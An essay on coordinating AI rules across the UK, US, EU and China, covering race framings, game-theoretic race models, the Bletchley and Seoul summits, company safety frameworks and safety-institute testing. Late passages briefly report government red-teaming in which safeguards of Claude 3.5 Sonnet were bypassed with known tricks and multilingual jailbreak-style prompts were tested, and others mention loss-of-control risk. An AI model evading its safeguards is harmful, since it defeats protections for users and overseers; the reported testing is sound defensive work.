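# International Partnership or Race: Coordinating AI Rules Across the UK, the US, the EU and China

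## What it means to coordinate national AI rules

Governments coordinate their rules on artificial intelligence (AI) when they arrange for those rules to fit together, whether through a treaty or a phone call between regulators. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that compares public policies, defines regulatory co-operation as any agreement between countries, formal or informal, to work together on designing, monitoring or enforcing rules. This definition, from its *Why does international regulatory co-operation matter and what is it?* (2021), is not specific to AI. For advanced AI, coordination mainly concerns the United States, China, the European Union and the United Kingdom. They compete over the technology but also share its effects. A model that a company trains in California can be used in Berlin and Manchester the same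 afternoon, under three sets of rules.

Most of the rules in dispute concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Frontier AI*, the UK government's discussion paper for the summit it hosted in 2023, defined the term as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". It excluded powerful but narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A definition that changes as the technology advances suits a summit better than a statute, because companies need to know in advance whether a law will apply to them. Some legislators have therefore set a numerical threshold. According to CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), California's is 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, and the state imposes its main duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

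Governments differ even in what they call the AI models they regulate. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* compares the "dual-use foundation models" of a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump has since revoked, with the EU's "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The two terms address the same problem but don't mean the same thing, so one government's law may cover a model from a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains such models, while another's does not.

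### Laws, standards and commitments

The word "rules" covers laws, technical standards and voluntary commitments, which differ greatly in how binding they are. A law comes from a legislature, or from an authority acting under one, and a company that breaks it faces a penalty. A technical standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out how to make, describe or test something. The OECD, following world trade law, defines standards as documents with which compliance is not mandatory; companies mostly follow them because their customers and suppliers do. A voluntary commitment is a promise by a company or a government, which loses little besides its reputation if it breaks the promise.

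All of these already exist for AI. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, list ethics principles from the OECD and UNESCO, voluntary codes from the G7, the work of standards bodies, EU legislation and a binding convention from the Council of Europe. Voluntary instruments can also become binding. A legislature can refer to a standard in a statute instead of writing out the engineering detail, and a practice that companies once promised to follow can become a legal duty, as publishing safety policies has for the largest developers in California. An announcement that two governments have "agreed on AI" therefore means little unless we know which kind of instrument they agreed on.

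### The degrees of coordination

Coordination also varies in how tightly it binds governments to one another. The slides *International regulatory cooperation* summarise the OECD's 2013 work, which ranks the options from dialogue, the loosest, to law made by supranational institutions, the tightest. Governments often use several of these options at once. Six degrees of coordination matter for AI.

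Exchanging information is the least binding form of coordination, because each government keeps its own rules and only tells the others what it knows. For example, 182 countries report outbreaks of animal disease in real time on a shared online system run by the World Organisation for Animal Health, which gives their neighbours a chance to act before an infection spreads. According to APEC, the forum of Pacific Rim economies, the OECD sees information exchange as the foundation of every other form of co-operation. The equivalent in AI would be an incident channel, an agreed way for one government to warn another of a serious accident or attack.

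Shared principles commit governments to common aims but let each government choose how to pursue them. In banking, for example, the Basel Committee brings together central banks and supervisors from the main financial centres and publishes core principles for good supervision. It has no legal power over any bank, and each country's supervisor applies the principles in its own way. Two countries can endorse "fairness" or "safety" and do opposite things, so principles are easy for governments to accept but settle few disputes.

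Interoperable rules are laws that differ but share enough definitions, tests or documents for one piece of compliance work to serve several of them. In the OECD's Mutual Acceptance of Data system, for example, governments accept chemical safety tests from one another's laboratories, but each decides what the results mean for its own market. The OECD estimates that this saves more than €309 million a year and calls it a rare case in which the costs and benefits of regulatory co-operation have been measured. Some sources use the term differently. The OECD treats interoperability as the goal of all regulatory co-operation, and CERRE treats it as another name for harmonisation. The narrower sense is worth keeping because it describes something governments can do without giving up their own laws.

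Mutual recognition goes further, in that one jurisdiction accepts compliance with another's rule as compliance with its own. Under an arrangement between Australia and New Zealand, shops in either country may sell most goods that meet the other's requirements. Recognition of whole rules is rare outside that arrangement and the EU. Most agreements cover only testing and certification, so that a laboratory in one country can certify a product against the importing country's rules. The OECD finds that even these agreements work only where the underlying rules are already similar and the governments have strong trust in each other's regulators.

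Harmonised law means that different jurisdictions adopt the same rule. An airline that cancels a flight owes its passengers compensation on the same terms in Lisbon and in Helsinki, because an EU regulation applies directly in every member state. The AI Act likewise harmonises law across the EU's 27 members. Jurisdictions that harmonise give up some sovereignty and may end up with a rule that suits none of them very well. National authorities can also enforce a common text differently. Partly for these reasons, governments have looked for alternatives. The OECD's *International Regulatory Co-operation* (2013) describes a general shift from complete harmonisation towards more flexible options, such as mutual recognition.

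A treaty with verification binds states under international law and lets each check that the others are complying. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and each sent inspectors to the other's sites to count them. The OECD's ladder places supranational law above treaties, but for rivals that have no common legislature and want none, a treaty with inspections is about the most binding agreement available.

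### What each of the four brings

The United States has most of the leading AI laboratories and the companies that design the most advanced chips. China has strong laboratories and officially prefers open models, many of them open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run the trained model. The EU has a very large market and a comprehensive AI law that applies to anyone selling into it. The UK has an AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, that tests frontier models for the government, but it has no dedicated AI law and its frontier industry is smaller than the American one.

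Governments also want different things from coordination. According to a CERRE study supported by Amazon and Microsoft, the US accepts co-operation that follows American priorities, while China wants a global system under the United Nations without expressly asking for uniform policies. "Middle powers" such as the UK and Japan favour common rules because the firms they most need to influence are outside their jurisdiction. The OECD has found that co-operation in general is easier between economies of unequal size, where one plainly makes the rules and the other takes them, than between economies of similar size. It is also harder on politically sensitive subjects. These findings are discouraging for AI coordination, since the US, China and the EU all expect to be rule-makers.

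### Race and partnership

In the race framing, states compete over AI, and the one that gets ahead gains at the others' expense. The White House introduces its *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 by saying that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" and that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set the global standards". The Hill reported that officials likened the contest to the space race. Setting the rules is part of winning, so a government that holds this view will gladly export its own standards but be slow to adopt anyone else's.

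The partnership framing treats AI as a source of shared risks and benefits that states manage better together, even while they compete. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, used it on 30 November 2026 in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). He asked nations to rally behind the principle that humans must always keep control of AI, and he offered AISI's expertise to other countries. Some campaigners want much more than a principle, and the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to agree on verifiable prohibitions, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026.

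A single government can frame AI as both a partnership and a race. China's 2025 policy on spreading AI through its economy describes the technology as an international public good, according to CERRE, while the country's 2017 plan set a goal of world leadership by 2030.

Arguments about the race often confuse whether states are racing with whether governments should make policy as if they were. Evidence can, at least in principle, settle the first question, though people who argue about it do not always mean a race to the same goal. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it "far from clear" that the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. They see less secrecy and looser technology controls than in the nuclear arms race, no obvious public sign that China is trying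 to build it first, and an American government that has let Nvidia sell some of its powerful chips to Chinese buyers. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the blunter argument that the story of a race between the two countries began as a fiction and that the real race is between companies, most of them American.

Others disagree. Outside observers generally told The Hill that the administration was not exaggerating the race or the importance of winning it, and CERRE concludes that the US and China increasingly see themselves in a two-player contest for dominance. These views conflict less than they seem to, because China can compete hard to lead in industry and to spread AI through its factories without trying to be first to superintelligence.

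Whether to race is a matter of policy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, define the case for racing as the claim that some actor, usually the US government, should race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches capable people at most mental work. They write that this case normally rests on four assumptions. One is that a rival is already racing or soon will be; otherwise there is no urgency. The case also depends heavily on the idea that powerful AI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. If both are true, the argument for racing is serious, because restraint by one side would give the advantage to the other. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, added a safety argument in 2024, that a country with a comfortable lead can give up some of it to make its systems safe, and can then negotiate an international safety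 regime from a position of strength.

Rendall and colleagues reply that the United States might lose such a race, that the race could cause a war, and that hurried developers could lose control of what they build. They doubt that China would do nothing while an American lead became decisive, or that Washington would use the lead to improve safety. These objections would hold even if China were racing as fast as it could, so proving that a race exists does not prove that anyone should join it. But whether a race exists can depend on whether the United States acts as if there is one. Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China is not racing today, it may feel compelled to start if the American belief in a race takes hold, in which case US policy would have created the race it mistakenly assumed.

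### Coordination between competitors

Rivals can coordinate too, and they need only a narrow common interest, such as avoiding an accident that would hurt both. Banks that compete for the same customers answer to supervisors who share principles, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed their missile treaty while they still had thousands of nuclear warheads pointed at each other. Kerry and colleagues expect rivals' common interest in AI to be similarly narrow. They noted in early 2025 that Washington and Beijing had each supported the other's UN resolution on AI, but that their direct co-operation was still tentative and dealt most concretely with preventing unintended conflict from autonomous weapons.

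Rivalry affects which degrees of coordination are possible, but it does not always rule out the stronger ones first. Mutual recognition is less binding than an arms treaty but requires more trust, because a regulator has to rely on a foreign regulator's work without having seen it done. The missile inspectors did not have to take anyone's word, because they could verify compliance themselves. Adversaries who would never accept each other's safety certificates may therefore still agree to a verified treaty.

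Whether it can do so for AI is an open problem. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, and tests of what a system can do are imprecise. An agreement to limit frontier development would depend on whether anyone could verify it and whether states would accept the monitoring. In the long run, better algorithms may also let developers build very dangerous systems on widely available hardware, leaving inspectors little to look for.

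## How AI came to be called a race, and what models of races show, to 2022

Researchers were warning of an AI arms race before most governments had an AI policy. In a 2015 open letter, prominent AI and robotics researchers predicted that if one major military power pushed ahead with autonomous weapons, others would almost certainly follow. The wider idea that countries were racing for AI in general, not just autonomous weapons, spread in 2017, helped by statements from China and Russia.

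In July 2017, China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI. In September, Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Two months later, John Allen, a retired US general, and Amir Husain, an AI entrepreneur, wrote an article that Gulf News reprinted as *The next space race is artificial intelligence*. They compared Putin's remark with a Cold War warning by Lyndon Johnson, who as Senate majority leader had told colleagues that the winner of the space race would gain "total control" over the Earth.

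American politicians and journalists took up the theme. The Intercept (2019) criticised the "maximum alarm and minimum meaning" of an article that compared China's AI effort with Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. At a Democratic presidential debate that November, the candidate Andrew Yang said the country was potentially "losing the AI arms race to China right now" (Foreign Policy, 2019).

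Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired it. Its final report in 2021 ran to more than 700 pages and made sweeping recommendations for American competitiveness and military use of AI. The report also has a chapter on the dangers of AI in war, as the defence analyst Paul Scharre points out in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). The commission expected Russia and China to field poorly tested systems, and it wanted the United States to explain to them how such systems could escalate a conflict by accident.

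### Objections to the metaphor

Critics responded to the race language almost at once. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of an actual race from those of the race narrative. Either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict more likely. They asked researchers to help find other ways to describe the rush to build powerful AI. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) drew on their work to argue that a race, real or imagined, makes precautions and dialogue between research groups less likely. It conceded, however, that in practice a race had begun long before.

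Scharre argued that the term "arms race" was inaccurate. He used the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, which covers only rivals that drive each other's military spending up abnormally fast, by more than 10% a year rather than the usual 4 to 5%. The US Department of Defense spent roughly $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. Private companies invested far more, but mostly not in weapons. AI is also a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile.

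This shows only that military budgets in 2020 did not fit one definition of an arms race. Scharre accepts that countries may well be racing to adopt AI across their industries, and early adopters could gain a great deal. Europe industrialised first, and its share of the world's manufactured goods rose from about a quarter in 1790 to 62% in 1900. It then became militarily dominant.

Scharre preferred to call the military competition a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer leave others less safe. If one side automates its forces to react faster, the other has to do the same, until battles move too quickly for political leaders to control. The fear of coming second can also lead armed forces to field systems before testing them properly. Scharre gave the example of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft whose developers were under pressure from a funding deadline,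 not a foreign rival. They ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic problem that later caused a crash, killing 19 service members. Scharre did not want the United States to stop competing, but he wanted it to test its systems thoroughly and stop making claims about an "AI arms race" that might tempt other countries to test theirs less.

### The space race as a comparison

The space race is in some ways a better comparison than an arms race, because it was never mainly about weapons. Barnhart (2022), in *Emerging Technologies, Prestige Motivations and the Dynamics of International Competition*, calls it a prestige race. At the peak, the United States spent more than 4% of its federal budget on space, largely to change how others saw it. A state that wants security can often settle for parity and can benefit from a secret weapon, but one that wants prestige needs a public achievement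 dramatic enough for non-experts to understand, and usually needs to get there first. If governments want AI for prestige, an agreement that leaves them equally capable will not satisfy them, even if it makes them all safer.

The comparison also fails because the moon landing was a clear finish, whereas AI develops continuously and has no agreed end point, as Scott argues in *Beyond the Space Race*. Even AGI has no agreed definition. Scott also points out that the space race helped to produce the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which the two rivals joined while still competing for prestige, two years before the first moon landing.

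There is probably also more than one AI race. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five between the United States and China, including races to innovate, to spread AI through the economy and to shape the global market for it. Ó hÉigeartaigh made a similar point earlier, in slides that the Future of Life Institute (2019) published. He described many existing competitions with changing leaders, and asked whether a race to AGI might instead give the winner an unassailable lead. The best-known formal model describes a race of this kind.

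### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, modelled an AI race four years before China's plan. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.

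The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, each losing team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

A reckless team can therefore beat a more capable one. A team with capability 0.6 and safety 0.5 scores 0.1, so it loses to a team with capability 0.4 and safety 0.2, which scores 0.2. The winner then has an 80% chance of causing a disaster. A reckless team is less likely to win this way when µ is large, because differences in capability then outweigh anything a team can gain by skimping on safety.

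To find out how much safety the teams choose, Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/µ.
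- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous. The expected loss is ε/n.

The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en), so the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. More enmity raises the risk. Adding teams also raises it, because each team is then less likely to win and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness.

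The risks teams take also depend on what they know about each other's capabilities. Teams that know only their own capability take more risks if they are weak and fewer if they are strong. When every team knows every capability, the most capable team always wins, but its lead limits how careful it can be. If it leads the second team by Δ and the enmity between teams is e, it chooses safety Δ/e, the highest level at which the second team has nothing to gain by taking more risk to overtake it. At maximum enmity, a lead of 0.1 means safety of 0.1 and a 90% chance of disaster.

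The formulas give the following probabilities of disaster at maximum enmity.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, µ = 1 | 5 teams, µ = 1 | 2 teams, µ = 2 | 5 teams, µ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 33% | 67% |
| All capabilities | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every column, but it isn't a practical policy because a government can hardly avoid knowing something about its own laboratories. Whether secrecy or openness is safer depends on enmity. With two teams, µ = 1 and enmity cut by half, the risk is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if both know everything. Extra teams can reduce the risk if skill matters a lot and capabilities are secret, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that can be careful without losing its lead.

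Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, sharing technology and building trust to reduce enmity. Rival states will not merge their AI programmes soon, so enmity is probably the factor diplomacy has the best chance of changing.

### Luck and openness

In that model the highest score always wins, which is a strong assumption about research. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023; in draft from 2022) adds luck. It models two states and uses a number m to measure how decisive a lead is. If the states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)), where e is now the mathematical constant, not enmity. A lead of 0.1 gives a state about a 52% chance of winning when m is 1 and about 73% when m is 10. The earlier model is the extreme case in which m is infinite.

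Luck gives states less reason to cut corners, because a small lead then has little effect on the result. It also changes the finding about openness. Two states that can see each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart, which gives the weaker one less reason to take risks, or that they are close, which leads both to cut corners. In a simulation with high enmity, the first effect was stronger when m was below about 6, making openness safer than secrecy, while secrecy was safer at higher values.

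The Cold War supplied examples of both effects. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that it was far behind, and the United States built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 it had more than 1,000. A credible look at the Soviet arsenal might have prevented much of this buildup. But Sputnik's launch showed the United States that a close rival was ahead, and this openness helped to start a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues picked these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases show that both effects can happen but not how common either is.

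The model implies that publishing AI capabilities is safest early on, while progress is uncertain and a small lead matters little. In 2023 the three researchers thought AI was still at that stage. They warned against media hype about language models because experts expected human-level AI to be decades away. Progress since then has been much faster. By their reasoning, states that expect rapid and predictable progress will see a lead as more decisive and take more risks to get one.

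A state that is behind but still able to catch up may be the most dangerous competitor. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of races between states, finds that a laggard holds back from risky technology if it is far behind or only moderately hostile. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support to the idea that position matters. Participants who were losing a simulated race chose unsafe development more often, and all participants took account of their opponent's earlier choices. The result may not apply to governments, but it suggests that a taste for risk does not fully explain unsafe development.

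### When competitors cooperate

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, ask why such races do not ruin every industry. All three worked at OpenAI at the time, and they wrote about companies. Drug companies also profit from being first, yet they do not keep cutting safety until their products are barely worth selling. They think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and customers keep safety above a minimum level. These pressures are weaker for AI, because customers can't easily judge how safe a model is, many of the harms fall on people who aren't customers, and a catastrophe could cost more than any company is able to pay.

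They conclude that AI companies face a collective action problem, in which all of them would be better off if all were careful, but each is tempted to be less careful than the rest. Cooperation here means only that each keeps up an acceptable level of safety. The companies can go on competing in everything else. It is more likely under five conditions:

- the companies trust each other;
- they gain a lot if all of them cooperate;
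- a company loses little if it cooperates and others do not;
- a company gains little by cheating;
- all of them lose a lot if everyone cheats.

Askell and colleagues disagree with the gloomier readings of race models mainly about how fixed the danger is. They also question whether there is a finish line, since AI may be a perpetual race to stay ahead. In many markets, the companies that arrive second do better because they learn from the leader's mistakes. If being first is worth little, companies don't have much reason to skimp on safety.

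### A worked example

Trust is a belief about what the other side will do, while the other four conditions are about payoffs. A small game with invented numbers shows why the difference matters. Two states, A and B, have the same safety rule for frontier AI, and each must decide whether to keep it or drop it. The table gives A's payoff first.

| | B keeps the rule | B drops the rule |
|---|---|---|
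| **A keeps the rule** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A drops the rule** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the rule, A gets 4 by dropping it and 3 by keeping it. If B drops the rule, A gets 1 by dropping it and 0 by keeping it. A therefore does better by dropping the rule whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both drop it and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping it. This is a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* finds the same structure in the argument for racing, but rejects that argument. Promises don't help in this game, because even a state that is certain its rival will keep the rule does better by dropping its own.

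Now suppose the states can check on each other. If one drops the rule alone, the other finds out with probability q before the first has gained anything, and then drops the rule too, which leaves both with 1. A state that drops the rule first therefore gets 4(1 − q) + q, or 4 − 3q, on average. If both keep it, each still gets 3. So when the other state is keeping the rule, keeping it is better if q exceeds 1/3, which means inspections can be far from perfect and still work.

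States still need some trust even with inspections. A state that keeps the rule when the other drops it gets only q on average, but it would get 1 by dropping the rule too, so "both drop" remains an equilibrium. Better inspection reduces the trust that a state needs. If q is 1/2, a state should keep the rule when it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to keep it. If q is 0.8, that threshold falls to 12.5%.

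The second change to the game leaves out inspection and lowers the payoff of 4 to 2, because a state that races alone may cause an accident that hurts it too. An essay in Time makes the stronger argument that the winner of an AI race may be advanced AI itself, in which case rushing can be a losing move. Let p be A's estimate of the probability that B will keep the rule. Keeping the rule gives A 3p on average, and dropping it gives A 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so keeping it is better when p is above 1/2.

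Neither state now wants to race alone, but each will race if it expects the other to. A speech that convinces A that B is racing can bring p below one half. A then drops the rule, which gives B a reason to do the same. In the original game the speech would have made no difference, because both states would have dropped the rule anyway. Framing can change expectations, so it matters only when a state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Verification changes the payoffs, so it can make cooperation possible even when reassurance could not.

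Governments may also disagree about which game they are in. Friendly rhetoric will not reassure a government that believes the lone racer's payoff is 4, while a government that believes it is 2 has less need of inspectors. Evidence about how dangerous frontier AI is can move a government from the first belief to the second, but it may not be enough. Rendall and colleagues fear that officials could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they thought falling behind was worse.

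### What the models leave out

Companies do most of the racing, and they can cut corners even when their government keeps its safety rule, or be careful in a country that has no rule. They also influence what governments believe. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies promoted the story of a race with China in newspaper ads, white papers and congressional hearings. A company that wants lighter regulation has a reason to make p look small.

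The models treat each state as a single player with fixed aims, which leaves out domestic politics. A president may care more about the next election than about an accident ten years away, and a new government may drop a rule its predecessor promised to keep. The models also assume that making AI safer slows its development. Abiri (2025) disputes this in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, which argues against the claim that deregulation wins the race.

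The worked example has only two players, but some models have more, such as the one in *To regulate or not* (2019), where unsafe developers move faster and avoid the cost of precautions but may lose everything in a disaster. Trust is harder with more players. Suppose that four powers play the last version of the game, and that if any one of them drops the rule, those that keep it get nothing. If a government is 80% confident in each of the other three, independently, the chance that all three will keep the rule is only about 51%, just enough to justify keeping it too. At 79% confidence, the chance falls to about 49%, and the government should drop the rule.

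## The first summits and shared commitments, 2023 and 2024

Early diplomacy on frontier AI produced many promises but very few ways to check whether they were kept. It began in earnest on 1 and 2 November 2023, when the British government held the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. About 150 people attended from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had invited China despite objections within his party, and China sent a vice-minister.

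### The Bletchley Declaration

The EU and 28 countries, including the United States, China and the UK, endorsed a joint declaration at the summit. According to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they agreed that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and they were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also took the partnership view, agreeing that many AI risks are international and best addressed through cooperation.

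The signatories promised to study the risks together, develop safety policies at home, support an international research network and meet again in 2024. They qualified their commitments five times with "where appropriate" or "as appropriate", and accepted that national approaches might differ. They appointed nobody to check progress. A government could therefore sign without changing any laws, and it would be hard to show that it had broken its promises.

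The declaration did lead to some work. The countries at Bletchley agreed to support a report on the state of the science, and the UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to chair it. In its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the UK government promised an advisory panel with representatives from the participating countries, including China. Bengio's team released an interim version in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) followed in February 2026. The reports assess evidence and leave policy to governments, which makes them easier for rivals to support. They give negotiators a common account of the risks, though no government has to act on it.

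On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries, the EU, and ten companies or company divisions agreed to a more demanding plan to collaborate on testing new models before and after release. China was not part of this group. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), governments would make sure that outsiders evaluated the frontier models developed in their countries, and would share the results with other countries where this was safe. The UK launched its AI Safety Institute, now AISI, to do the testing, and the United States announced its own institute during the summit.

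No law obliged the companies to hand over their models. Four major developers had agreed to pre-release testing, but in April 2024 Politico reported that three of them had not yet given AISI access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). Access improved later that year. The American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024, examining its abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development. They also tried to get past its safeguards, and the American institute succeeded in most of its attempts using publicly known tricks.

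### The Hiroshima code

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, G7 leaders issued eleven guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The G7 is a group of rich democracies in which the EU also takes part, and its leaders had started this work in Hiroshima in May. Under the code, developers should look for risks before and after release, report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, protect the models from theft and help users recognise AI-generated content. Participants at Bletchley expected the principles and code to become a baseline for frontier developers.

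The G7 had no way to find out whether companies were following the code, so it asked the OECD to build a reporting scheme, which opened in February 2025. Developers answer a standard questionnaire about their practices, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations reported in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Participation is voluntary, and the OECD does not audit the answers.

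The questionnaire is still useful because companies in different countries answer the same questions. If regulators accepted those answers as part of the filings they require, their rules would be more interoperable. China is outside the G7 and had no part in writing the code.

### Two resolutions at the United Nations

In 2024 the United States and China each took a resolution on AI to the UN General Assembly. The American one, adopted on 21 March, promoted "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. It called on states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law. The Chinese one, adopted on 1 July, aimed to help developing countries build their own AI capacity. It also called for an open and non-discriminatory business environment, which suited China because it faced American controls on advanced chips.

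Each government supported the other's text, and the Assembly adopted both without a vote. General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, and neither government had to report on what it did next. Both texts also left out military AI, the subject on which the two countries had the most reason to fear each other. The two governments held separate, narrower talks that year in Geneva and Lima.

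Kerry and colleagues see competition in the American and Chinese resolutions, even though the two endorse the same general aims. Each was partly an appeal to poorer countries, which want access to AI and are future customers for American and Chinese companies as well as potential allies for both governments. China followed up its resolution in December 2024 by starting a "group of friends" at the UN with Zambia to promote AI capacity-building.

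### What companies promised in Seoul

South Korea and the UK hosted the next summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. The same ten countries and the EU that had backed the testing plan at Bletchley signed the leaders' declaration. China did not sign, as *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) points out. Ministers also aimed to develop proposals on severe AI risks before the next summit, in Paris.

The companies made the more specific promises. Sixteen initially signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, the French company Mistral and China's Zhipu. Four more joined later. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), required each company to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. In it, the company had to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable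 and explain how it would stay below them. If it could not keep a model's risks below those thresholds, it promised not to develop or deploy the model.

That is a strong promise, but each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them. Under the commitments, companies should explain "how, if at all," governments and other outsiders take part in the assessment, so a company can comply by stating that no outsiders take part.

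When the deadline arrived, The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, found that most of the original sixteen had failed to keep every part of the promise. Some of them caught up. The best published count is METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by an organisation that evaluates AI models. By December 2025, it showed the following for the 20 signatories:

| Result | Number | Companies |
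|---|---|---|
| Published a safety framework | 12 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Published something narrower | 2 | IBM, Samsung |
| Published no framework | 6 | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Ten months after the deadline, 60% of the signatories had kept the promise to publish. None of the three Chinese signatories had, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also records, but some American, French and Emirati companies had not published either.

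*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. The standard is demanding for a young industry, and the study assessed only what companies had written, not what they did. But a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall was avoidable.

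The vague wording matters most for the strictest Seoul promise, that companies would stop if they could not control the risks. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for pausing development, and it is often unclear who would decide. Some companies weakened their commitments in later versions without clear justification, although they had promised in Seoul to explain such changes publicly. Several also measure risk relative to their competitors, so their safety policies could let one company use another's carelessness as an excuse, which is the kind of decline that race models predict.

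Some signatories also did poorly in later assessments. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI from the United States, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from Europe, with Mistral in last place. xAI and Mistral had signed the commitments in Seoul, but DeepSeek had not.

### The network of safety institutes

The eleven parties in Seoul also agreed to cooperate on AI safety science, in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), published by the UK government. The agreement led to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States.

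Members have no legal duty to test anything or to accept one another's results. Their main task is to make tests comparable, because two institutes can get different results from the same model if they word their questions differently. In a first trial, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on its academic knowledge, its ability to work in several languages and whether it invented facts when summarising a text.

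In a larger exercise led by Singapore, the institutes tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages, since a model that refuses to help with a crime in English might help in Swahili. The exercise covered two open-weight models and ten languages, including Farsi, Swahili, Telugu, Mandarin and Cantonese. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts covering violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to trick the model into ignoring its rules. An AI model judged the answers, and human reviewers checked its judgments.

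The strength of the safeguards varied by language and type of harm. The automated judge was also less reliable in some languages than in others, so an institute that relied on it alone could have passed an unsafe model. These findings are useful to any government that wants to accept foreign test results. However, the tests did not cover the most dangerous abilities of unreleased models, which institutes still need the developers' permission to test.

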